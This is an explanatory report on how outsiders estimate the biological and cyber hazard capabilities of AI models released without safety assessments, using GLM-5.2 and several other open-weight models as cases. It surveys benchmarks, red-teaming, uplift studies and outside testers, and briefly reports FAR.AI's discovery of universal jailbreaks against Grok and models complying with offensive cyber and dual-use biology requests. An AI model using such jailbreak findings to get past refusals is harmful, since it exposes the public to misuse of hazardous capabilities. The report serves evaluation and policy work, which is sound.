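# Estimating the biological and cyber capability of AI models released without safety assessments

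## What is an undocumented model, and what do outsiders want to know about it?

Before releasing a large AI model, companies often test whether it can help someone make a biological weapon and whether it can carry out or assist with a cyberattack. Many publish the results. Other models come out with scores in mathematics, coding and science but no results on either hazard, so outsiders have to estimate from other evidence what the model could do if misused.

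GLM-5.2 is a recent example. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released it on 16 June 2026 as an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters, run it and modify it. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.2-FP8*, has 19 rows of benchmark results for reasoning, coding and agentic work (tasks in which a model uses tools over many steps), but none of them cover cyberattacks, biology or safety. Three weeks after the release, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, published its own tests. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), Z.ai had reported no results on cyber benchmarks or safeguards.

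An undocumented model is one that its developer released without publishing an assessment of its hazardous capabilities, whether or not the developer tested it privately. A model card, or system card, is the document in which a developer reports how it tested a model and what it found. A card can report coding scores and omit hazardous capabilities. GLM-5.2 was undocumented in this sense at its release, despite its careful model card.

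### Untested, unpublished or late

When a developer releases a model without safety test results, it may not have run the tests, or it may have run them and withheld the results. It may also publish only some of the results, or publish them late, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 before the model card. Outsiders cannot tell an untested model from one whose results were withheld.

The GLM series shows how hard it is to tell these cases apart. Z.ai's card for *GLM-5.1* reported a score of 68.7% on CyberGym, a benchmark of about 1,500 tasks that involve software vulnerabilities. The card for the next model, GLM-5.2, had no cyber results. Z.ai published them two months later, in August 2026, on the card for *GLM-5.3*, which compares the two models on three cyber benchmarks. The table does not show whether Z.ai already had GLM-5.2's results in June and held them back, or ran the tests in August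 for comparison. None of the three cards has a result on hazardous biology.

By August Z.ai was handling cyber capability differently. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

The reason for the gap matters to anyone estimating the model's capability. If the developer has private results, it may publish them one day, and the estimate can then be checked against them. If the developer never tested, it decided to release the model without measuring the hazard, and possibly nobody else with full access has measured it either.

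Partial publication is harder to classify than either. One cyber score in a table of coding results is better than none, but it is hardly an assessment. Developers also have good reason to omit some details of biology tests, because those details can be sensitive. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) graded developers' reports against STREAM, a reporting standard with 28 criteria for chemical and biological benchmarks. Where a developer cited security as its reason for omitting a detail, the paper allowed a third party's attestation as a substitute.

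### Capability, willingness and risk

Hazardous capability is the ability to give substantial help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) describes what this could involve. A model might find vulnerabilities in hardware or software, write code that exploits them, and make good decisions inside a network while evading detection. It might also give actionable instructions for building a weapon or contribute to discoveries that make new weapons possible. The paper treats a model's propensity to cause harm, including how well it resists malicious users, as a separate matter.

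Refusal rates measure a model's willingness to comply, not its skill, and they depend a good deal on how someone asks. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious cyber requests that CAISI gave it, but it refused none of the ten tasks CAISI took from ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

CAISI's biology test is an even less direct measure of capability. It graded whether GLM-5.2 complied with sensitive biological questions and how many relevant keywords its answers contained. CAISI states that the test does not assess accuracy, so a model that gave nonsensical answers containing the right keywords would score well. GLM-5.2 answered more of these questions than the US models CAISI tested, which is a finding about its safeguards, but the test did not measure how much the answers would help anyone. The closest measure of biological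 ability in CAISI's report is a pair of general science benchmarks that mix biology with chemistry and physics.

Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitoring that limit what users can obtain from a model. They interfere with measuring capability because a test of skill normally counts a refusal as a failure. CAISI therefore ran its capability tests on versions of the leading US models without system-level safeguards, the layers a company puts around a model, but left the training inside every model unchanged. An open-weight model may come with no such layers, and whoever hosts it decides whether to add them. This makes its refusals weaker evidence of what people can eventually do with it than a hosted model's refusals would be.

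Real-world risk is a separate quantity, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Both depend on things that no test of a model measures, such as who wants to do harm, what materials they can get and how good the defences are. Shevlane and colleagues point out that even well-resourced terrorist groups often fail, but still recommend treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misuses it. That rule is reasonable for a developer deciding whether to release a model, but it does not make a capability score a forecast of harm.

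### What a developer's own assessment contains

A full assessment usually starts with hazard benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks meant to measure knowledge or skill relevant to biological or cyber harm. They are easy to repeat and make it easy to compare models, but they have well-known weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues mention multiple-choice questions that a model can answer using shortcuts, and "saturated" benchmarks, on which so many models score near the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between them.

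Red-teaming is less standardised. A group of people, possibly experts in the field, look for the worst that a model can do, adapting their approach to what they find. The outcome depends heavily on who is in the group and how much access they have. Bengio and colleagues stress that a red team's failure to find a dangerous capability does not prove that the model lacks one.

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. An uplift study measures this directly by giving one group the model and another group, for example, only the internet. Of these methods, it comes closest to measuring what people worry about, because it tests whether a person gets further with the model, not just whether the model knows the answer. However, it needs human participants and takes time.

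Developers can run these tests on versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and they can put serious effort into elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. They can use better prompts, allow repeated attempts or train the model further. They can also increase the inference budget, which is the number of tokens (pieces of text) or steps the model may use on one task, or improve the scaffold, which is the software around the model that lets it use tools and act over many steps.

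Finally, the developer compares the evidence with a threshold it set in advance and decides which precautions the model needs. Often the developer finds only that it cannot rule out a danger. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. An undocumented model comes with no public decision of this kind, so outsiders lack both the test scores and an interpretation of them by someone with full access to the model.

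Shevlane and colleagues hold that there is no substitute for a developer's internal testing, since its staff know the model's design and have deeper access than an outsider gets through an API (the interface through which programmers send requests to a hosted model). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that independent auditors check developers' practices and safety claims with "deep, secure access to non-public information". People who test an undocumented model on their own initiative have neither the developer's knowledge and access nor the access proposed for auditors.

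### What outsiders can use instead

The easiest evidence for outsiders to get is the general capability scores already published on leaderboards and model cards. These scores come from tests of reasoning, science, mathematics or coding, or from an index that combines several, and they don't target a specific hazard. An outsider can use such a score as a proxy, meaning an estimate of a capability that it does not measure directly. For example, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.2 scored 91.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. This score is some evidence that the model knows biology, but much weaker evidence that it could guide someone through laboratory work.

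Public scores may also overstate a model's ability. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on its own unpublished software test. One possible reason for such a gap is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test questions, answers or the underlying material. The two sides may also have measured different skills.

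Running a hazard benchmark costs more, and a large open-weight model requires powerful hardware. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, ran it on its own cloud servers, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its set-up. It then gave the model a standard scaffold and a fixed budget, for example 300 messages per task on ExploitBench. This directly measures a relevant skill, but only under those conditions.

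Those conditions can matter a lot, so some outsiders do serious elicitation of their own, which produces the most expensive evidence. Tencent (2026), the Chinese technology company, put GLM-5.1 inside a purpose-built security system and reached 84.0% on CyberGym, compared with the 68.7% Z.ai had reported for the same model. There is no sharp line between an ordinary benchmark run and one with elicitation. For example, CAISI's mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 would have been 5 to 10% lower without a short prompt from Z.ai on formatting the answer.

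### Rank, level and threshold

People who ask how dangerous an undocumented model is may want to know any of three things, and there can be good evidence about one but almost none about another.

Rank is the model's position relative to other models. CAISI estimates it with a statistical method from educational testing called item response theory. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

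p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

CAISI fits the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties to a large table of results, then sets the scale so that gaining 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. A model that solves a task half the time would solve it about ten times in eleven if it gained 400 points. On this scale, GLM-5.2 scored close to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, in cyber ability, and close to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, in overall ability.

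A model's rank is easy to restate as a lag, the time between its release and that of the earliest frontier model with similar scores. GLM-5.2's lag is about four months in cyber and six months overall, so the overall figure alone would understate its cyber ability. Results also vary between cyber tasks. In late June, Mint's *Chinese startup claims it can match Mythos level performance* reported that researchers had got GLM-5.2, with additional prompting, to match Mythos, an Anthropic model with restricted access, at finding bugs. But on ExploitBench, which tests what a model can build from a known bug, CAISI measured 21.4% for GLM-5.2 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

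Level is what the model can do in absolute terms, and the formula for rank cannot supply it. Adding the same number to every θ and every δ leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged, so the scale has no natural zero and a position on it means something only relative to other models. To learn the level, one has to look at the tasks. When Irregular, an AI security firm, ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, the model completed three of them at least once, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. That result holds regardless of how other models perform, but its significance depends on how closely the simulations resemble defended networks.

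A danger threshold is a level of capability beyond which a developer or government would act differently, for instance by withholding a model or adding safeguards. Developers tend to define these thresholds in terms of people, such as whether a model could meaningfully help a novice. A rank or benchmark percentage alone isn't enough to establish this. If an undocumented model matches a documented one whose developer has published a threshold decision, the same decision might apply to both, but only if the models match in the domain that the threshold concerns. CAISI's results at least make that comparison possible for GLM-5.2 in cyber. In biology, CAISI published neither a rank nor a level on any test of hazardous skill, so a threshold judgement would have to start from the general science scores.

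## How do outsiders get to test these models, and which have they tested?

Anyone with enough hardware can download GLM-5.2 and test it. xAI keeps the weights of its current Grok models private, so outsiders have to test them as ordinary customers or with xAI's help. The kind of access limits what a test can measure, and it may partly explain why some developers' models have had several outside tests and others apparently none.

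### Getting access and checking the set-up

CAISI had the most control over its test of GLM-5.2 because it ran the downloaded weights on its own servers. It warns that tests through Z.ai's API or other companies that host the model might give different results, especially on safeguards.

SaferAI, a non-profit, tested GLM-5.2 through the public API as an ordinary customer, without Z.ai's cooperation, so it didn't have to run a very large model itself. But a tester using an API must trust that it serves the advertised model, and any filter in front of the model affects the results. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive cyber or dual-use biology (biology that is useful for both ordinary research and weapons), according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

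A tester who has a model's weights still has to choose a version and settings. CAISI ran the FP8 version of GLM-5.2, which stores the parameters as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. This saves memory but can make a model slightly worse. CAISI chose it because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users. It also used Z.ai's recommended settings, including the system prompt (standing instructions to the model) and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words.

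The next step is to check that the model works properly, which CAISI did with GPQA Diamond and the AIME 2026 mathematics competition. The model scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond (standard error 2 points), almost exactly what Z.ai had reported. This is good evidence that neither the installation nor the 8-bit version damaged the model's ability to answer questions. It is weaker evidence about the cyber tests, where the model has to use tools over hundreds of steps and a poor scaffold could lower its scores without affecting GPQA.

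Small faults in the test set-up can make a model seem to know less than it does. Reflection, a company that develops open-weight models, ran into this problem when it compared its model, Beam, with 12 others. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the testing software's template for multiple-choice answers included a dollar sign. Some models copied the sign into their answers, and the software then treated clear answers as missing. Reflection removed the sign before grading, for every model.

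### Running the test and reporting the result

A tester needs benchmarks that suit the hazard and results from other models on the same benchmarks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has 96 short cyber tasks, but it used only 70 to compare GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with older closed models, so that the results would be comparable with its historical ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also describes tests on simulated company networks that experts built for the purpose.

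Then the tester sets a budget. AISI gave each model five attempts at each short task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. CAISI allowed 1 million "weighted" tokens per task on its hacking puzzles, counted as

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input.

An agent rereads its earlier work at nearly every step, so its total input grows quickly. CAISI's formula gives this rereading very little weight, so its budget of 1 million weighted tokens isn't directly comparable to AISI's 2.5 million. Anyone comparing the two results needs to know how each institute counted tokens.

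The computing can be cheap. AISI estimates that one 100-million-token run on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices, compared with roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. AISI averaged ten runs per model, so ten runs with GLM-5.2 would cost under $500 at those prices. Building a realistic network for the model to attack presumably costs more.

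Refusals need their own column in the results. AISI simply retried the tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro refused, and a few more attempts were enough. Reflection counted refusals separately on World-Class Biology, a set of 96 hard research questions, which makes it possible to split the score:

accuracy = (1 − refusal rate) × accuracy on the questions answered.

Beam refused 4.9% of the time and was right in 39.8% of its other responses. Counting refusals as wrong gives the 37.9% that Reflection reports. Leaving refusals out doesn't necessarily make comparisons between models fairer, because two models may refuse different questions and so be scored on different sets. On its multiple-choice biology tests, Reflection didn't classify refusals and marked them as wrong answers.

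Free-text answers also need a grader. Reflection used three language models, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B, and counted a World-Class Biology answer as correct if at least two of them accepted it. The answer key and the majority vote should limit grading mistakes. However, all three graders were also among the 13 models compared, so each helped grade its own answers.

Finally, the tester should report uncertainty. If a model succeeds on a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, the standard error of that share is

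√(p(1 − p) / n).

GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of CTF-Archive, CAISI's set of 285 hacking puzzles. The formula gives a standard error of 2.9 percentage points, which matches the figure CAISI reports. The error is much larger on small benchmarks. Reflection's two agentic biology tests had ten DNA sequences each, and on ten tasks the standard error for a model that succeeds half the time is about 16 points. Reflection ran every test three times, which reduces the random variation within each task but doesn't make the ten sequences more representative.

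The standard error covers only this kind of chance variation, not differences in how evaluators set up their tests. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public coding benchmark, tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because of its system prompt, scaffold and token budget. A score can also be partly an estimate, as when CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of the hacking puzzles and used its statistical model to fill in a score of 32% for the full set.

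### What changes with a closed model

Outsiders can test a closed model only with the developer's safeguards in place. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports biology and cyber scores from before xAI applied its safeguards, and states that the model's input filter refuses almost all direct requests about restricted chemical and biological knowledge. An outsider who sends sensitive biology questions to the same model may mostly be measuring the filter. The Next Web reported that SaferAI had this problem with Claude Opus 4.7, which refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its cyber benchmark.

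A developer can also replace the model behind its API during or after a test without telling anyone. Testers who download the weights avoid this problem because they can keep the same copy. Even invited testers may not get the final version. xAI gave outside evaluators an early snapshot of Grok 4.20, but its own published results come from the final version unless it says otherwise. The outside evaluators examined refusals and deception. The biology and cyber capability scores are xAI's own and cover only the model's single-agent mode, although xAI also offers a mode in which several agents work together.

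Access to the tests is another obstacle, for open and closed models alike. Writers of good hazard benchmarks often keep the questions private because the material is sensitive and a developer could train on published answers. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, wrote the biology tests that Reflection used. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes three of them as non-public and says that SecureBio licenses its evaluations to several leading AI companies. So an outsider running GLM-5.2 on its own servers would still need SecureBio's permission to give it the most relevant questions.

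### Which models outsiders have tested

Outside testers have focused on Chinese open-weight models, especially Z.ai's. The table lists one recent model for each developer and includes tests of earlier models where they add information.

| Developer and model | Hazard results the developer published | Outside biology tests | Outside cyber tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| xAI, Grok 4.6 | A model card; biology and cyber scores for the earlier Grok 4.20 | LatchBio (refusals, pathogen surveillance, routine biology) | None found |
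| Mistral, Mistral Large 4 | None found | None found | None found |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | An evaluation of critical risks under Amazon's own framework | None found | None found |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 | Three cyber benchmarks, no biology | Reflection; SaferAI for GLM-5.2 | CAISI, Irregular, Anthropic; AISI and SaferAI for GLM-5.2 |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro | None found | Reflection | CAISI (partial), AISI |
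| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | None found | Reflection | Anthropic |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.8 Max | None found | Reflection | None found |

Where an entry says "None found", someone may still have tested the model, because evaluators often keep results private and a single line in a long technical report is easy to miss. Amazon's entry is based on a citation of the Nova Premier evaluation in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

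The entries also differ a lot in depth. LatchBio, a company that makes software for biological research, tested whether Grok 4.6 could spot 46 hazardous tasks disguised as ordinary research and analyse messy genetic data to track pathogens. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) presents the results as evidence of good safeguards and useful biology skills. They are some evidence of general biological ability, but none of the tests was designed to measure how much Grok could help with a weapon. The best-known outside result for Grok 4.5 is also about safeguards. The Next Web reported that the non-profit FAR.AI had found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's refusals on many topics.

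Reflection tested Kimi K3 on biology by giving ten novices access to it and ten others access to Beam, then having an expert grade the laboratory plans they wrote. This is closer to an uplift study than anything else in the table, although it compared two models and had no group working without AI.

AISI said it would test Kimi K3's cyber capabilities once Moonshot released the weights. Anthropic ran an exploitation test on Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, according to *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* in Tom's Hardware.

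### Who the testers are and what they want

Government institutes pick models for reasons of national security. CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, and AISI chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each was a candidate for the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release. The institutes may never test a good model that is far less capable than the leaders, which may be why we found no government tests of Mistral's models. CAISI also has access that most outsiders lack, such as to versions of leading American models without system-level safeguards.

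China also has an institutional tester, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covered cyber offence and biological and chemical risks. The laboratory published an updated version by Liu, Yu and colleagues in February 2026, but that was four months before GLM-5.2 came out.

Non-profits have funders, customers and opinions, although they don't sell models. SecureBio's income includes philanthropic grants, licence fees from AI companies and a contract with CAISI, according to Mueller and Donoughe. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos told reporters that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", and SaferAI's finding that a capable open-weight model refused nothing supports his case. RAND's *Canary* describes a philanthropically funded project by RAND, a research institute, and METR, which evaluates how well AI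 systems act autonomously. The project aims to test models before release, so it will probably be more useful for models whose developers cooperate than for those whose developers publish nothing.

Commercial evaluators may have model developers as clients. Irregular, which tested GLM-5.3 on simulated attacks, also evaluated Beam's cyber capability before Reflection released it. Other companies test models on the kinds of work their customers do. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reports that two security companies, Semgrep and Graphistry, found GLM-5.2 competitive at particular tasks in finding vulnerabilities and investigating security incidents. eWeek says this is evidence about assisted analysis and does not show that GLM-5.2 matches Anthropic's Mythos at building exploits.

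Rival laboratories have the most obvious conflict of interest. In September, Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 in the post *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic sells closed models, is considering a stock market listing and is asking for regulation, so it gains if a free competitor looks dangerous.

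Reflection releases open weights, but it too has a reason to want its rivals to score high. It rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", which it defines as not materially expanding the threat compared with similar open-weight models. The more capable those models look, the easier it is for Beam to qualify for that rating.

None of this shows that either company distorted its results, and both have the skill and computing power to test models well. The best protection against distortion is a second tester with different interests. GLM-5.3 has one for cyber capability, CAISI, which published its assessment twelve days before Anthropic's and also found the model highly capable. For biology, the table lists Reflection as the only tester of Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 Max and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so any estimate of their biological capability depends heavily on one competitor's work.

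### Why public leaderboards fall behind

Hazard leaderboards go out of date quickly, though they would otherwise be the easiest place to look up an undocumented model. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* tracks scores on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. In early April 2026 the page carried a notice that it had not been updated for four months. It listed ten models, the newest of which was Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. All ten came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the page covered none of the developers in the table above.

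Claude Opus 4.5 led that list with 48%. A few days later, xAI published VCT scores of 55% for Grok 4 and 54% for Grok 4.20. Both scores are higher, but xAI may not have used the same questions or settings. The test has also changed. TakeOverBench describes 322 questions, while the July 2026 release that Reflection used has 279, and Reflection ran only the 107 that don't need images. A leaderboard that copied in each new VCT score would be more current but would mix results from different tests.

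Automation could help with the delay. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) presents a public dashboard that grades models on risks including cyber offence. But many of its tests grade the model's reply to a harmful request. One cyber test's scale runs from a flat refusal to a complete answer with working code, so a highly skilled model that refuses gets the same safe grade as one that couldn't have written the code.

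## What have independent biology tests found, and what do they measure?

Outsiders usually start measuring an undocumented model's knowledge of biology with a test that anyone can download. These tests are cheap to run, and they supplied many of the published biology results for DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral models in 2025. Some consist largely of textbook questions, while others are so hard that practising virologists get most of the questions wrong.

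### What the main benchmarks measure

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark tests knowledge related to weapons. Its biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 multiple-choice questions, and its creators removed the most sensitive material before publishing it. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the biology tests of eight AI developers for Epoch AI, a research institute. They think many WMDP questions resemble a science quiz, possibly because WMDP's creators intended it for research on "unlearning", which means removing hazardous knowledge from a model.

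LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, has over 2,400 multiple-choice questions about biologists' everyday work. In the part called ProtocolQA, the model reads a faulty laboratory protocol and a description of what went wrong, then picks the change that would fix it. Cloning Scenarios has 33 long problems about copying and joining pieces of DNA. Other parts involve finding facts in papers and databases or interpreting DNA sequences. FutureHouse didn't design LAB-Bench to measure dangerous skills.

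BioLP-Bench also uses protocols with planted errors, but it gives the model no answer options. The model has to ignore harmless changes and find the mistake that would make the experiment fail. A second language model grades the reply.

The original version of VCT, SecureBio's virology troubleshooting test, has 322 questions, which often include an image. SecureBio tried to write questions that people can't answer by searching the web. Many depend on tacit knowledge, which people learn by working in a laboratory and rarely write down.

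| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Size | Human baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WMDP-Bio | Answer questions about hazardous biology | 1,273 questions | 60.5% (two experts without outside resources) |
| ProtocolQA, in LAB-Bench | Choose the fix for a faulty protocol | 108 questions | 79.0% (human experts) |
| Cloning Scenarios, in LAB-Bench | Solve long problems in DNA cloning | 33 questions | 60.0% (human experts) |
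| BioLP-Bench | Find the critical error in a protocol | 800 cases | 38.4% (people with at least a relevant bachelor's degree and laboratory experience) |
| VCT | Troubleshoot virology experiments | 322 questions | 22.1% (virologists with internet access, in their own sub-fields) |

A claim that a model "beats experts" can mean different things depending on the baseline. RAND's baseline for WMDP-Bio comes from two experts who had up to a week but couldn't look anything up, and two other experts might have scored several points higher or lower. Someone planning an attack would have the internet, so a model outscoring two people who worked from memory isn't very informative.

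The human baseline in the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is harder to dismiss because the virologists could search the web and answered only questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in April 2025, about twice their average, so it was clearly better at answering these questions. The test didn't measure the rest of a virologist's work, which includes doing experiments and trying again when one fails.

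### Private tests and tests with tools

Mueller and Donoughe describe how SecureBio moved during 2025 towards tests in which a model uses tools and works through a longer task. The "hard cases" they want to measure in 2026 include agentic systems, linked tools and help for people who are already leading experts.

Some developers already run tests of this kind. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists long-form virology tasks that Anthropic developed with SecureBio. Anthropic uses them to check whether a model can help people with little expertise through the core steps of a biological threat. *BioTIER* (2026), a refusal benchmark, cites *ABC-Bench* (June 2026), another agentic biology test.

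Agentic tests probably resemble real assistance more closely than a quiz does, but they are harder for outsiders to use. They need a working scaffold, and each task takes so long that test sets tend to be small.

Keeping questions private also prevents readers from judging whether the questions are good. Ho and Berg had this problem with the tests that developers described in their model cards. They couldn't work out what a score meant for most of the tests that weren't public benchmarks. They accept that some secrecy is reasonable, but some cards also left out harmless details, such as the range of possible scores.

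### What the Shanghai laboratory found for DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published biology scores for 18 models, including several from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral that had no published biology assessment. It tested each model with Inspect, the UK institute's open-source testing software, and asked most questions only once. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models. Claude Sonnet 4 was tested without its extended reasoning mode.

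| Model | WMDP-Bio | ProtocolQA | BioLP-Bench | Cloning Scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human experts | 60.5 | 79.0 | 38.4 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 86.3 | 76.9 | 20.9 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 84.4 | 48.1 | 11.4 | 36.4 |
| Alibaba Qwen3-32B | 83.4 | 63.0 | 18.9 | 24.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 79.4 | 47.2 | 14.7 | 24.2 |
| Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4 | 83.0 | 63.9 | 44.6 | 33.3 |
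| OpenAI o4-mini | 87.7 | 64.8 | 45.1 | 45.5 |

All 18 models beat the experts on WMDP-Bio, including a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters. On BioLP-Bench, only o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 beat them, and every open-weight model was far behind.

DeepSeek R1 ranked differently on the two troubleshooting tests. It had the best ProtocolQA score of any model in the comparison, 12 points ahead of o4-mini. On BioLP-Bench, o4-mini scored more than twice as high as R1, and R1 also scored below Alibaba's much smaller QwQ-32B. One possible reason is that choosing a fix from a list is easier than noticing an error that nobody has pointed out. R1's lead on ProtocolQA may also be partly due to chance, since the standard error of the 12-point gap is about 6 points. The 24-point gap on BioLP-Bench is more than ten times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

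The test settings probably lowered some scores. The laboratory gave the models no tools, even for the parts of LAB-Bench that FutureHouse designed for models with tools. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B scored 1.2% on SuppQA, which requires finding information in the supplements to scientific papers. This is much lower than random guessing would score. LAB-Bench offers "insufficient information" as an answer, and the model may well have chosen it most of the time because it didn't have the documents.

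Reasoning made a large difference too. Qwen3-32B scored 63.0% on ProtocolQA when it reasoned before answering and 46.3% when it didn't, with the same weights. An outsider who tested it only with reasoning off would have concluded that it was about as good as Mistral Small.

### What "could not rule out" meant

The laboratory could not rule out that most of the models were in its "yellow zone" for biological and chemical risk, an early-warning level at which a developer should strengthen its precautions. No model reached the red zone, which would mean suspending development or deployment.

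The laboratory set two yellow lines for biology. The line for troubleshooting is the average error rate of human experts on BioLP-Bench and ProtocolQA:

[(1 − 0.384) + (1 − 0.790)] / 2 = 0.413.

A model would cross the line if its average error rate were below 41.3%. The scores above give error rates of about 45% for o4-mini, 51% for DeepSeek R1 and 69% for Mistral Small, so none of them crossed it. But the laboratory noted that it had tested under "low-elicitation conditions", and that the best models might cross the line with more effort to draw out their abilities.

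The other line combines hazardous knowledge with refusals. A model's safety score is the average of its error rates on two knowledge tests (WMDP-Bio and a test of predicting whether proteins are toxic) and its refusal rates on two sets of harmful questions. A score below 55% counts as a warning. DeepSeek R1 scores about 40% and V3 about 29%. V3's score is worse because it refused less, even though R1 did better on both knowledge tests.

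Half of this measure is about willingness, so a model that crosses the threshold isn't necessarily dangerously capable. The laboratory calls its thresholds preliminary and wants detailed study of possible threats before anyone relies on the thresholds.

### What testers have published since then

Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, has tracked models from 15 developers since the third quarter of 2025. According to its *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, four models beat the experts on BioLP-Bench that quarter, and two did so on Cloning Scenarios. In Shanghai's July comparison, the best Cloning Scenarios score had been 45.5%, compared with the experts' 60%. The two organisations may have used different settings, but new models had also come out in between, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the two that beat the experts on Cloning Scenarios.

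Concordia found that open-weight and closed models were broadly similar in capability and safety, except in biology, where open-weight models scored "notably lower". It doesn't specify whether they scored lower on capability, safeguards or both.

Concordia's best-known numbers are its risk indices, which are hard to use as capability estimates. Models from the GPT and Claude families were among the top scorers on the biology benchmarks, but both families had consistently low risk indices in biology, presumably because of their refusals. The index for Tencent's Hunyuan models rose steeply, which could mean that the models had learned more biology or that they refused less. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in August 2026 that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Those results are hard to interpret for the same reason, and the indices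 also cover hazards other than biology.

The most direct outside evidence on GLM-5.2 comes from SaferAI, which ran the LAB-Bench and BioMysteryBench benchmarks. The Next Web reported that the model trailed Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by a few months in both biology and cyber. This is useful evidence that GLM-5.2 is good at biology, but weaker evidence about whether it could help make weapons, because LAB-Bench tests ordinary research skills. A small gap on LAB-Bench may also occur because the test has become too easy for all three models.

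Moonshot's Kimi models have had less attention. OpenAI used Kimi K2, along with DeepSeek and Qwen models, as a baseline in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), which also includes results from SecureBio. Reflection's comparison includes the more recent Kimi K3 and is the main published case of SecureBio's private tests run on the newest Chinese models.

Independent biology tests provide even less evidence about xAI's and Mistral's models. The Shanghai comparison included no Grok model, and LatchBio's later tests of Grok 4.6 covered refusals and routine analysis. The only Mistral model in the Shanghai comparison was a 24-billion-parameter model from March 2025, whose results are little help in estimating what Mistral Large 4 can do.

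Some institutes have tested many models without making the results usable for estimating the capability of an unassessed model. Ho and Berg count over 30 language models across RAND's biology studies and five in a 2024 evaluation by AISI, but some of this work doesn't name the models. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that models are up to 90% better than human experts at supporting laboratory troubleshooting, but that figure describes the best models AISI tested and doesn't give a result for any particular undocumented model.

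### Why CAISI's biology test is no substitute

CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 graded compliance and detail, not accuracy, so its results are a poor measure of capability. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of the sensitive questions than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, which would suggest that it knows less biology if the results were read as capability scores. But on CAISI's general science tests, it scored one point higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro on both GPQA Diamond and FrontierScience.

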